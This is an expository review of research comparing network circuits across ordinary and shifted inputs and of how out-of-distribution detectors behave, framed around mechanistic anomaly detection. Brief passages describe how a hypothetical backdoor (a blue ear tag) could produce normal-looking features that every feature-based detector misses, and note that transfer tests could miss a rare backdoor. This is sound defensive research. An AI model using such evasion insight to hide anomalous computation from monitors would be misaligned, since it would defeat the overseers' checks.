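Comparing the circuits a network uses on ordinary and unfamiliar inputs is a more direct way to study how it processes an unfamiliar image than relying on a detector, whose alarm does not show this. A circuit is a subgraph of the network's components and connections that suffices for most of its performance on a task.

A circuit describes how a network processes a particular set of inputs. Even with fixed weights, circuits found on two sets of inputs can differ because the network uses different parts for each set. For example, a network might recognise photographed dogs mostly by fur and sketched dogs mostly by outline. The circuits can also differ because the search happened to pick different parts, even though the network did the same thing both times.

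### How to find a circuit

In a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, attention heads and blocks of neurons called MLPs read from a shared stream of numbers and add their output to it. Researchers draw this as a graph whose nodes are the heads and MLPs, with an edge from each node to every later node that can read its output. Even a fairly small language model can have 80,000 edges.

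Activation patching measures how much an edge in a circuit affects the model's output. For example, the task might be to predict "seven" after reading "lamp river coat seven", some other words, and then "lamp river coat" again.

1. Run the model on this clean prompt and record its probabilities for the next word.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the repeated part, and store all the activations. This prompt gives the model no reason to say "seven".
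3. Run the clean prompt again, but send the stored activation from the corrupted run along one edge.

If the probabilities hardly change, that edge carried nothing needed for the task. ACDC, an automated search method, tests the edges one by one and cuts each one whose removal changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. The remaining edges are the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit that matches the full model less closely.

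Researchers compare circuits in two main ways. The first is to count the parts they share. The Jaccard index divides the number of edges in both circuits by the number in at least one, so two circuits of 100 edges that share 60 have an overlap of 60/140, or 0.43. The second is a transfer test, which keeps only the first circuit intact and measures how well the network does on the inputs used to find the second.

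These comparisons can disagree when a network has spare parts. Suppose that two heads both copy the right word and either would be enough. Once the search has cut one of them, the other becomes essential, so the circuit contains whichever head the search happened to keep. Two searches can then return circuits with different copying heads, each of which does the other's job perfectly. (Functional attribution avoids this problem because it compares inputs without picking out parts.)

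### Copying rare words and common words

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* whether language models use different computations to copy rare and common words. Only the words change, so this is a covariate shift. Each prompt lists five words, then a target word, then ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from one of four frequency bands, based on how often they occur in the models' training text. Each band has 703 lowercase words, and the mix of word lengths is the same across bands. A control condition samples words from all four bands according to their natural frequency.

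ACDC was run on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Using three fresh sets of prompts for each of five conditions gave 75 circuits in total. Removing a circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 circuits and to at most 0.44% (one prompt in 225) for the other six. In the four larger models, each circuit on its own kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. The smallest model often fails the task even with nothing removed.

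Judged by structure, frequency seems to matter:

| Model | Edges in the average circuit | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy kept by edges common to all five conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 71% |
| 160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 67% |
| 410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 53% |
| 1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 45% |
| 1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 14% |

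In every model, circuits from the same band overlap more than circuits from different bands, by more than chance would explain. In the four larger models, rare words also produce larger circuits. But the difference in overlap is at most 0.032, and two searches within one band find very different circuits. In the 1.4B model, only about a quarter of the edges found for a band appear in all three of its circuits.

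In every model above 70M, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The edges common to all five do little on their own in the larger models, which makes those models look specialised in the last column. The edges missing from this stricter set are therefore mostly ones that the search found for most bands but happened to drop for one or two.

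Bayat Makou and colleagues also started from the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges specific to one band, and measured how much accuracy rose on each condition. Their transfer efficiency is

efficiency = (average gain on the other conditions) / (gain on the band's own prompts)

When a band's edges were added, the accuracy gain on the other prompts was 81% of the gain on the band's own prompts in the 70M model, and between 93% and 97% in the other models. In the 1.4B model, for example, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the band's own prompts and by 0.733 on the others. The percentage would be near 0 if the added edges helped only on their own band's prompts.

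In all five models, the accuracy gain on the band's own prompts equals the difference in accuracy between the common edges and the full circuit. The added set therefore seems to have included every edge in the band's circuit outside the common edges, not just those unique to the band. If so, the result shows that whole circuits transfer well, which is still evidence against separate computations, but it provides little evidence about the edges found for only one band. Other results suggest those edges matter little, since about 90% of them appear in only one of the three searches and they have 0% accuracy on their own.

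The 1.4B model is an exception to the averages. Its circuits from the two rarer bands reached 92.1% on the more common words, but its circuits from the more common bands reached only 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the larger circuits for rare words contain most of what the smaller ones use. Results from a second task support this explanation. The models had to choose "is" or "are" to agree with a subject when a noun of the opposite number stood in between. Rare subjects did not consistently produce larger circuits, and in four of the five models, circuits from common subjects transferred better to rare ones than the reverse. Circuits again transferred well between bands, with efficiencies from 0.94 to 0.99.

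Bayat Makou and colleagues also ran a test that does not depend on circuits. They took the activations at the last position of one prompt and inserted them into a prompt from another band. In models above 70M parameters, the altered run gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, about as often as when both prompts came from the same band. The swap worked best in late layers, where the model has probably already computed the answer. The test therefore shows that the model represents the answer in the same form for rare and common words, but not that it finds the answer in the same way.

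One difference is that the models' predictions settle on the final answer later for rare words, after 78% to 90% of the layers, compared with 61% to 72% for common words. The cause is unclear.

### What the transfer test could have missed

A circuit's measured performance depends on how researchers run it. In edge-level evaluation, only the edges the search selected carry normal activations. In source-level evaluation, every component with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing edges. If a head sends its output to fifty later components and the search selected one of those connections, edge-level evaluation preserves only that one, while source-level evaluation preserves all fifty.

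In the 1.4B model, the edges common to all five conditions have an accuracy of about 0.12 when evaluated at edge level and about 0.97 at source level, so source-level evaluation would make this incomplete circuit look nearly perfect. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies evaluate at component level, where circuits with quite different connections can all look faithful because the test restores connections that the search removed.

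The transfer test can also miss small differences. Depending on the model, it has an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for circuits on their own band. A separate mechanism that handled one prompt in a thousand could change accuracy by at most 0.1 points, so the test would almost certainly miss it. The result therefore describes how the models usually copy words and can't rule out a rare anomaly such as a backdoor.

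Circuits had an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own band, and it was statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues think the advantage comes from replacing cut activations with ones from a corrupted prompt. It disappeared when they set those activations to zero instead, but the three largest models then did little better than chance, which left little performance to compare. When they used average activations, the advantage was not significant, though in the 1.4B model the gain was 0.141 on the band's own prompts and 0.093 on the others. There is no reliable evidence of a separate computation for rare words, but a small difference remains possible.

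They also checked whether their method would find a real difference. They trained ten small transformers on a task with two cues. After one cue, the model has to find an earlier occurrence of a word and answer with whatever followed it. After the other, it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it memorised in training. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads in the later layers damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. This showed, without any circuit search, that the six models used separate computations for the two rules.

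| Comparison of circuits in the six models | Overlap | Accuracy when one does the other's job |
|---|---|---|
| Same cue, different sets of prompts | 0.789 | 0.999 |
| Different cues | 0.211 | 0.577 |

The accuracy of 0.577 is close to guessing, because the model chooses between the two rules' answers. The method can therefore detect a clean split. But the six models had to have such a split to qualify, so the control doesn't show how well the method works on computations that share most of their parts, as those for Alice's and Bob's rules may in the quirky models.

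ACDC also decides whether to keep each edge once for the whole prompt, so if rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, their circuits would look identical. Bayat Makou and colleagues found slight differences of this kind between bands, but did not search each position separately.

### Image classes in unfamiliar pictures

For vision models, researchers usually find one circuit per class. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) start with example images of one class, such as digital watches. In each layer they keep the channels that matter most for these images (a channel is a group of units that respond to the same pattern anywhere in the picture). To test the circuit, they set all other channels to zero and count how often the network still answers "digital watch".

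Different example images can give a different circuit. To deal with this, the method deletes each example with probability 0.6, finds a circuit from the remaining examples, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a channel only if, allowing for sampling error, the channel belongs to more than 95% of the circuits, and drops the rest.

This procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. If p is the deletion probability and τ the required share, each certified decision to keep or exclude a channel stays the same for any r changes to the examples, where

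r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so r is 1 and the guarantee covers adding, removing or swapping a single image. To cover five changes with the same τ, each run would have to delete about 89% of the images. Replacing every photograph with a sketch changes far more images than that guarantee could cover, so any claim about distribution shift needs experimental evidence.

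In the watch example, the channels that certification drops mostly respond to hands and wrists, and the ones it keeps respond to watch faces and dials. Certification removes features that only some of the example images support, so it would probably keep a shortcut present in nearly all of them. For example, if almost every cow stands on grass, the channels for grass are as stable as the channels for cows.

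The experiments used 100 ImageNet classes and a network called ResNet-101. The circuits came from ordinary ImageNet pictures, and each then had to work on harder ones:

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| ImageNet-C (noise, blur and similar damage) | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses, settings and so on) | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
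| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because networks get them wrong) | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet-O (objects outside the 1,000 classes) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The watch circuit, a small part of the network, gets 94% on pictures where the full network gets 7%, but all of those pictures are labelled as watches. A network that answered "digital watch" to everything would get 100%. Removing the channels that matter for other classes pushes the network towards that answer, so part of the improvement may come from weaker competition between classes. Measuring how much would require running the watch circuit on pictures of other things.

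Anani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on each shifted dataset and compared them with the ImageNet circuits for the same classes. Overall, certified circuits had a higher median overlap than ordinary ones, and their overlaps varied less from class to class. The improvement was largest on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. The researchers made the comparison at the circuit size where certified circuits were furthest ahead in accuracy, which may have favoured those circuits. The overlaps also lack a baseline. Two circuits for the same class have to produce the same answer, so they probably share many channels whatever the images look like. Overlaps between circuits for different classes would show how much of the agreement is specific to the class.

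ImageNet-O was the exception, with overlaps that varied widely for both kinds of circuit. It is also the only one of these sets with semantic shift, so its "accuracy" can't measure correct answers. The scores must use some other label, most likely the class that networks tend to mistake each object for. That would explain why the full network scores higher on these pictures than on ordinary ones (0.81 against 0.78). If so, a circuit with a high score makes that same mistake.

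With such labels, the overlap on ImageNet-O would address the question about the horse on grass that the network classifies as "cow". A high overlap would suggest that the network mistakes the object through the same channels that recognise the real class, and a low overlap would suggest that it uses different ones. Anani and colleagues take the wide variation to mean that circuits change for some classes and not for others. Small numbers of images per class could also produce it, because a circuit found from a few images is noisy. Without a transfer test, the two explanations are hard to separate.

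### A score for drift and entanglement

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) compares circuits for the same class and for different classes. Its main dataset, PACS, has seven classes, such as dogs, horses and guitars, in four domains: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches.

They take a network pretrained on ImageNet, freeze it, insert small modules called adapters near the end, and train only the adapters and the final layer. To find the circuit for "dog" in cartoons, they switch off one adapter unit at a time (or one attention head, in vision transformers) and record how far the score for "dog" falls on cartoon dogs. They keep the units with the largest effects and link them according to how much switching one off changes the next. The circuits therefore cover only a few late stages of the network.

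A graph kernel, which here counts small tree-shaped patterns that two graphs share, gives the similarity of two circuits on a scale from 0 to 1. Let S_ij be the similarity between the circuit for class i in one domain and the circuit for class j in another. Two things can go wrong. Circuit drift means that the circuit for a class differs between domains, so S_ii is low. Circuit entanglement means that the circuits for different classes resemble each other, so S_ij is high for i ≠ j. For c classes, the circuit alignment score is

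score = (1/c) × (sum of S_ii over all i) − 1/(c(c − 1)) × (sum of S_ij over all i ≠ j)

Here is how it works for cows and camels, with invented similarities:

| | Cow with cow | Camel with camel | Cow with camel | Camel with cow | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Drift | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Entanglement | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

The last two rows have the same score, so one has to look at the individual similarities to see what went wrong.

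Label shift doesn't change the pictures within each class, so the circuit for each class should stay the same apart from search noise. Pure concept shift can change the circuits even when the network stays the same. For example, when the company changes its filing rule, the pictures with both animals move from one set of examples to the other, and the next search may find different circuits. Banerjee and colleagues select images by their labels, so this can affect their score.

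### How the score can do without target data

Banerjee and colleagues want to predict how well a model will do in a domain it has never seen. To test this, they train on three PACS domains and hold out the fourth. Their score compares circuits across only the three training domains, so it needs no pictures from the fourth. For a model trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons, the score measures whether "dog" has a similar circuit in all three. If it does, they guess that the model will also handle sketches.

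They describe this as prediction from the weights alone, but training the adapters and finding the circuits both require labelled images from the training domains. The method also assumes that the unseen domain resembles the known ones in the relevant way. Their mathematics treats all domains as random draws from one large population.

They scored 48 models, covering four architectures, four training methods and three regularisation settings. The table shows the rank correlation between each measure and accuracy on the held-out PACS domain, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order:

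| Measure | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Circuit alignment score | 0.88 |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 0.73 |
| CKA | 0.58 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 |
| RSA | 0.14 |

CKA, SVCCA and RSA are standard measures of how similar two sets of activations are. The circuit score reached 0.82 on Office-Home and 0.79 on DomainNet, two larger benchmarks.

The comparison with activation-based measures is unclear because Banerjee and colleagues describe the three measures in two ways. In one place they say they computed them from the circuits, converted to vectors, and in another from the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. Only the second version tests whether circuits carry information that activations lack. Either way, accuracy on the training domains is the strongest baseline in the table, and it takes much less computation.

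Correlations across a mixed pool of models can also mislead. Across the five models studied by Bayat Makou and colleagues, circuit size and the share of edges common to all conditions had a correlation of 0.96, but the correlation within single models averaged 0.01. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, models cluster by training method, with ordinary training low on both score and accuracy and invariant risk minimisation high on both. Score and accuracy still have correlations of 0.91 to 0.95 among models of the same architecture, but those models differ in training method, so the score may partly indicate which method produced the model.

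### The assumption behind the ranking

The claim that the score ranks models correctly has two steps. The first concerns chance. Suppose that two models' average scores over all possible domains differ by m, and that this difference varies from domain to domain with standard deviation σ. If one samples M domains, then

chance of ranking the two models wrongly ≤ σ² / (M × m²)

The bound falls towards zero as the number of domains M grows, but benchmarks have few domains. With three domains and σ equal to m, the bound is one third.

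The second step is the monotonicity assumption, which says that a model with higher average accuracy across domains than another also has a higher average score. Banerjee and colleagues checked this but did not prove it. A rank correlation of 0.88 shows that it holds only roughly. If scores and accuracies both followed something like a bell curve, about 15% of model pairs would be in the wrong order. They say the exceptions mostly involve models with very similar accuracy.

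Banerjee and colleagues prove that if a model is perfectly accurate in every domain, its circuits for a class must share some structure across domains, and its circuits for different classes must differ. The proof depends on each class having some inputs that could occur in both domains. This is doubtful for photographs and sketches, since they measured almost no overlap between the two in the network's features.

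A shortcut could break the assumption for less accurate models. Suppose the cow-and-camel classifier trains on daylight, dusk and slightly blurred photographs, and cows stand on grass in all three sets. The circuit for "cow" would probably be much the same in each set and clearly different from the one for "camel", so the score would be high. The classifier would still fail on cows at dairy farms in dry country.

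### Whether a shift reroutes the computation

Banerjee and colleagues say that distribution shift reroutes the computation inside a network, but Bayat Makou and colleagues say that finding different circuits is not enough to show that the computation differs. With fixed weights, a given input always takes the same route through the network. Rerouting can therefore only mean that the network uses different parts for the new inputs than for the old ones, or uses the same parts in different proportions.

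Part of the disagreement may come from the size of the shifts. Both groups compared the difference between domains or bands with the difference between repeated searches on the same kind of input:

| Average difference between circuits | Same kind of input | Different kinds of input |
|---|---|---|
| Copying in Pythia-1.4B, by word frequency | 0.615 | 0.634 |
| Image classes in PACS, by style | 0.096 | 0.501 |

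The rows use different measures (1 minus the edge overlap, and 1 minus the kernel similarity), so only comparisons within a row make sense. Going from common to rare words adds little to the search noise, but going from one visual style to another makes the circuits about five times as different. A change of style therefore probably makes the model use different units, and Banerjee and colleagues' result shouldn't be dismissed as search noise.

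But the difference may still not matter for what the network computes. If a network has several equivalent ways to recognise a dog, a small change in the pictures could consistently lead the search to a different one. Repeated searches would then agree within a style but differ between styles, even though either circuit might work on both. One could test this by running the photograph circuit for "dog" on sketches of dogs and checking whether it does as well as the sketch circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend this test, whereas Banerjee and colleagues base their case on comparing the graphs.

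Their theory also has two requirements that are hard to meet together. A good measure must distinguish models that compute the same function through different circuits. But the proof about perfectly accurate models allows circuits to differ by "functionally redundant rerouting" and requires a similarity measure that ignores such differences. A kernel that compares the shapes of graphs cannot identify which differences are redundant. If spare routes are as common in image networks as they seem to be in the Pythia models, some of the measured drift is harmless.

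### Prompts with the same task and different wording

Overlap can also mislead in the opposite direction, when circuits share parts that do different things. A well-known case is indirect object identification. Given "After Nora and Tom left the bakery, Tom handed a loaf to", the model should say "Nora". The circuit described for this task in GPT-2 Small includes "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a finding by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) that this circuit can fail systematically on certain types of harmless input. A circuit that works well on average can therefore miss what the model does on some ordinary prompts.

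Franco and colleagues (2026) looked for a separate circuit for each prompt by tracing how information flows through a single run of the model, without patching. In GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B, the circuits fell into families that matched the wording of the prompt, such as the order of the names. A head could keep its role across wordings while carrying different internal signals, so a name mover that copies the right name in two prompts may respond to different information in each.

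They did not test whether the circuit from one family also works for another, so these could be different mechanisms or variations on one. ARC's approach has the same difficulty with its explanations, because how it classifies a new input depends on how finely one divides the computation.

Mechanistic anomaly detection judges single outputs, so circuits for single prompts suit it better than circuits for whole sets of inputs. One could trace the circuit for each new prompt and check whether it belongs to a family that already occurred in the trusted set. But a new wording alone might start a new family, which would cause false alarms. A harmful computation might also use familiar heads with unfamiliar signals, and a check that looks only at which parts are active would miss it.

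## What out-of-distribution detectors respond to

Finding a circuit can take tens of thousands of runs of a network, but an out-of-distribution detector for images usually needs only one, because it calculates a score from values the network already computes. Researchers have tested dozens of these detectors on images with known kinds of shift. The results are indirect evidence of what a network does with unfamiliar images, but only if one knows what each score measures.

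### What the scores measure

Most detectors for image classifiers use only the last two steps of the computation. The network first turns the picture into a list of activations z, its features. The final layer then calculates one number per class, the logits, as Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b a list of constants. The main scores are:

- **Softmax confidence.** This converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1 and takes the largest. A low value raises the alarm. A close relative, the maximum logit, skips the conversion.
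- **Feature distance.** This measures how far z lies from the features of the training images, for example as the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average.
- **Feature norm.** This is the length of z, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A short z raises the alarm.

*CORE* (2026), which proposes a detector, points out that the logits depend only on the part of z that W uses. Suppose the cow-and-camel classifier has features for sand, grass and hair length, and its final layer compares only the first two. A cow on grass gives (0, 4, 1) and a long-maned horse on grass gives (0, 4, 3). Their logits are identical, so no score based on logits can distinguish them. A distance score could, because the horse's hair-length value is unusual.

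None of these scores shows how the network arrived at z. Suppose the blue-tag backdoor works by setting the sand feature to 4 and the grass feature to 0. A tagged cow on grass then has the same features as a camel on sand, so every score calculated from z is normal, although the backdoor produced z. Conversely, a distance-based detector can flag the long-maned horse even though the network labeled it by its usual comparison of grass with sand.

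### New classes in familiar and unfamiliar styles

Zhang and colleagues made the most complete comparison, running about 40 methods on the same sets of images. The table gives AUROCs for five of them, with a small network trained on CIFAR-10 and a larger one trained on ImageNet. ASH removes many of the activations in a late layer before computing the logits.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
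|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Maximum logit | 0.875 | 0.911 | 0.765 | 0.896 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Distance to nearest neighbours | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

On ImageNet, softmax confidence separates images of known classes from images of similar new classes with an AUROC of 0.76. So in a random pair with one image of each kind, the classifier is more confident about the new-class image about 24% of the time. New classes therefore often activate enough of the usual features to produce a confident prediction.

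Far images are easier to detect in every row, but it's hard to say why because, as the definitions in *OpenOOD* imply, they tend to differ from the training data in style as well as in class, and a high score may be due to either. On CIFAR-100, softmax confidence didn't find far images easier, scoring 0.803 on near images and 0.778 on far ones. The far images there include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, which people would find no harder than the near images to tell from photographs of animals and vehicles, so the network's confidence evidently doesn't follow how strange an image looks to people.

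The scores also depend on the type of network. ASH lost much of its lead when Zhang and colleagues replaced the ResNet with transformers, while a variant of Mahalanobis distance improved. *CORE* found that the gap between convolutional networks and transformers was largest for feature-based detectors and smallest for those that use logits. Two networks may process the same picture differently, but a detector tuned to the typical activations of one architecture can also fail on another for reasons unrelated to how unusual the computation is.

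### Known classes in a new style

In a full-spectrum test, a detector should accept images of known classes, even in a new style, and reject only images of new classes. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) concluded that existing detectors relied mostly on changes in style. Ordinary benchmarks had hidden this because far out-of-distribution images usually differ from the training images in style as well as class.

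Zhang and colleagues tested this on ImageNet by adding three sets of images that the detector should also accept: photographs with noise, blur or similar damage; renditions such as paintings and cartoons; and newly collected photographs of the same classes. For most detectors, the AUROC on near-OOD images fell by more than 10 percentage points.

One can work out how the detectors did on the added images alone. The original set had 45,000 images and the added ones number about 50,000 (10,000 damaged photographs, 30,000 renditions and 10,000 new photographs). AUROC is an average over the images that count as normal, so

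AUROC on the mixture = (45/95) × AUROC on ordinary images + (50/95) × AUROC on added images

Solving for the last term gives the figures in the right-hand column. GradNorm is a score based on final-layer gradients, and SHE compares features with a stored pattern for the predicted class.

| Detector and new classes | Ordinary images only | Mixture | Added images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, near | 0.760 | 0.608 | 0.47 |
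| GradNorm, near | 0.730 | 0.627 | 0.53 |
| SHE, near | 0.738 | 0.612 | 0.50 |
| Softmax confidence, far | 0.852 | 0.723 | 0.61 |
| GradNorm, far | 0.903 | 0.835 | 0.77 |
| SHE, far | 0.909 | 0.830 | 0.76 |

All three detectors are close to chance at telling a known object in a new style from a new object similar to the known ones. Softmax confidence is slightly worse than chance because it tends to be a little lower for a cartoon of a known animal than for a photograph of an unknown one.

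Rejecting an added image loses a correct answer only if the classifier would have been right, and it often gets these images wrong. Its accuracy was 76.2% on ordinary images and 54.4% on the mixture, which implies about 35% on the added ones. If a threshold rejects half of the added images, and the classifier is equally accurate on the rejected and accepted ones, the detector would discard a correct answer on about 17% of the added images. With softmax confidence the share is probably lower, because confident answers are more often right. This is only a rough estimate, because the published averages don't separate correct from incorrect answers.

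Detectors trained only on normal examples have the same weakness. *Invariant Anomaly Detection under Distribution Shifts* (Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank whose transactions mostly take place in business hours. A detector may learn to rely on the time of day, so that it flags legitimate transactions made at night and misses fraud at noon.

Carvalho and colleagues use an example with three numbers to explain what a detector should ignore. Normal cases satisfy x₁ = x₂, and x₃ describes the environment, which was always 0 in the training data. A representation that keeps all three numbers makes every normal case from a new environment look anomalous. One that keeps only x₁ can't distinguish the normal case (1, 1, 1) from the anomaly (1, 2, 1). The right representation keeps x₁ and x₂. To approximate it, they add a training penalty for differences between the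 representations of normal cases from different environments. They report that the penalty made all the methods they tested more robust.

This suggests including photographs from several cameras and times of day in a trusted set, so that a detector can learn which variation is harmless. But the penalty trains the detector to ignore whatever differed between environments. If some of the trusted photographs came from a farm that uses blue ear tags, the detector could learn to ignore the tags too.

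### Familiar features that fail to appear

Dietterich and Guyer (2022) argue in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that logit-based scores work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features. A network learns features that help distinguish the training classes. A new kind of object contains fewer of the patterns that activate these features, so the logit for every class stays low. The detector can therefore flag the object even if the network represents nothing new about it.

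They trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and counted how many features exceeded an activation of 1. Images of the known classes averaged about ten such features and images of the other four about six. A second experiment looked at which features were responsible:

1. They trained a network on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and kept seven others, including cats and buses, as new classes.
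2. In photographs of the known classes, they blurred the object and left the background alone. If blurring changed a feature's activation, the feature depended at least partly on the object.
3. For each photograph of a new class, they calculated how much each feature contributed to the highest logit (its activation times its weight) and compared this with the average for known objects.

In the photograph with the lowest maximum logit, the features that normally respond to the object and raise the class's logit contributed 6.2 less than usual. Features that respond to the object's absence and lower the logit accounted for another 1.1 of the drop, and all other object-dependent features for less than 0.2. Across all 857 photographs of new classes, the first group of features explained nearly all of the variation in the maximum logit. But for the new objects with the highest logits, these features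 contributed more than they do for an average known object.

If the hypothesis is right, hiding a known object should make it look new, and blurring the known objects did lower the AUROC from 0.671 to 0.540. Training on extra classes should also create more specific features and so improve detection. When Dietterich and Guyer added 80 classes to the 10 known ones in CIFAR-100, the AUROC rose from 0.757 to 0.886.

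Their other prediction has held up less well. They expected the maximum logit to beat Mahalanobis distance because it uses only the features relevant to each class, and in their tests it did, scoring 0.883 against 0.597 on CIFAR-10. It also beat plain Mahalanobis distance in the later benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, but other distances beat both on near images for CIFAR-10. Feature distances can evidently carry information about new classes that the maximum logit does not.

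Later work also showed that a lack of familiarity doesn't reveal every new category. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for new categories so similar to the training ones that networks confidently mistake them for known ones. This fits the hypothesis, because a category similar to a known class lacks few of its features. Dietterich and Guyer used the same reasoning to predict that detectors would miss a new object in an image that also contains a known one, because the known object activates all the usual features.

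Under the hypothesis, the model's last step still adds up the evidence for each class, but the terms are smaller. A photograph that yields half the usual evidence for "dog" and is labeled "dog" has gone through the same last step as any other dog photograph. The experiments examined only that step, so they don't show whether the earlier layers computed the remaining features normally.

### Outputs that drift towards a constant

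In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that when the familiar features become weak enough, the network's constants often determine the output. As inputs get further from the training data, predictions tend to approach the best guess one could make without seeing the input. For a classifier, that guess is the proportions of the classes in the training data.

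In tests on eight image and text datasets, with both convolutional networks and transformers, the networks' predictions tended to be closer to the constant answer when the inputs were more unusual. A small model trained to tell each set of inputs from the training data measured how unusual the set was. The product-review dataset is weaker evidence than the others because it kept only the shifted reviews that the model had classified wrongly, and wrong answers may lie closer to the constant anyway.

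In a trained network, the weights of each layer respond mainly to a few directions, and the features of training images lie mostly along them. Features of unfamiliar images lie partly outside these directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer while the constants added at each layer stay the same. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the constant answer. They found the same pattern when they gave sketches and renditions to a network trained on ImageNet.

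Suppose that 30% of the cow-and-camel classifier's training photographs show camels, and that its logit for "camel" is the ground signal plus a constant of −0.85. The constant alone gives a probability of 30%. On clear sand the ground signal is 5.

| Strength of the ground signal | Logit | Probability of "camel" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.15 | 98% | Camel |
| Half | 1.65 | 84% | Camel |
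| One tenth | −0.35 | 41% | Cow |
| None | −0.85 | 30% | Cow |

In the third row, the ground still counts toward "camel", but the constant outweighs it. The constant almost never decides the label on the trusted photographs, so this label meets the definition of a mechanistic anomaly, even though nothing new has become active. But the constant is part of the sum in every row, so the change is gradual and no single point marks the end of the usual mechanism.

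Developers can use the drift toward a constant answer. In one experiment, a network predicted the reward for naming each of ten classes (+1 if right, −4 if wrong) or for declining to answer (0). Always naming the same class would give an average reward of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5, so the best constant answer is to decline. The network declined more often as Kang and colleagues added noise to the pictures, while a standard classifier never declined.

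Kang and colleagues also report exceptions to this drift. Adversarial images of digits produced larger activations than ordinary ones and moved the output away from the constant. The same happened when a network that estimates people's ages from photographs received faces with impulse noise (scattered extreme pixels). Its estimates rose with the noise, possibly because it treated uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, the usual mechanism responded unusually strongly and gave a wrong answer, much as it does when desert sand leads a classifier to mislabel a cow.

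Their main experiments concern covariate shift, so they provide little evidence about new classes. The near-out-of-distribution results for softmax confidence suggest that the drift is weak there, since a strong drift would have made new classes much easier to detect. The results for restyled images fit the theory better, because confidence on them was, on average, about as low as on new classes.

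### Which inputs a detector should flag

Whether these results count as failures depends on what a detector is for. For Zhang and colleagues, it should flag new classes and accept known ones in any style. Averly and Chao proposed a different target in 2023, which is to flag an input if the model at hand gets it wrong, whatever the reason. (Rabanser and colleagues had already applied a similar standard to whole populations when they called a shift harmful only if it damages the model's accuracy.) Others want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. With the definition of a mechanistic anomaly, that makes four targets, and they disagree about simple cases:

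| Photograph and label | New class | Wrong label | Foreign to the training data | Unusual mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand, "camel" | No | Yes | No | No |
| Pencil sketch of a camel, "camel" | No | No | Yes | Depends on the network |
| Horse on grass, "cow" | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cow on concrete, "cow", from a stored image | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tagged cow on grass, "camel" | No | Yes | No | Yes |

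The tagged cow is in-distribution because the attacker put tagged cows into the training data, so even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would not flag it.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that the usual detectors cannot reliably find out-of-distribution inputs. A distance score measures how far an input's features are from those seen in training, and a confidence score measures how uncertain the model is about which known label to assign. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution, and a classifier has no reason to learn features that would determine this. In one of the paper's tests, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given images of dogs. The features of dogs and cats largely overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537 for detecting the dogs.

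They also trained a linear classifier directly on the features of known and new images to estimate how much of the error better scoring could remove. Even this classifier, which had seen the new images in training, could not cleanly separate the two on the harder datasets. Using only the most informative feature directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than ten percentage points on average, but those directions differ from one set of new images to the next and are not known in advance.

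The oracle is linear and uses only the last layer's features, so a curved boundary or activations from earlier layers might separate the images better. Li and colleagues therefore go too far in calling the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses features.

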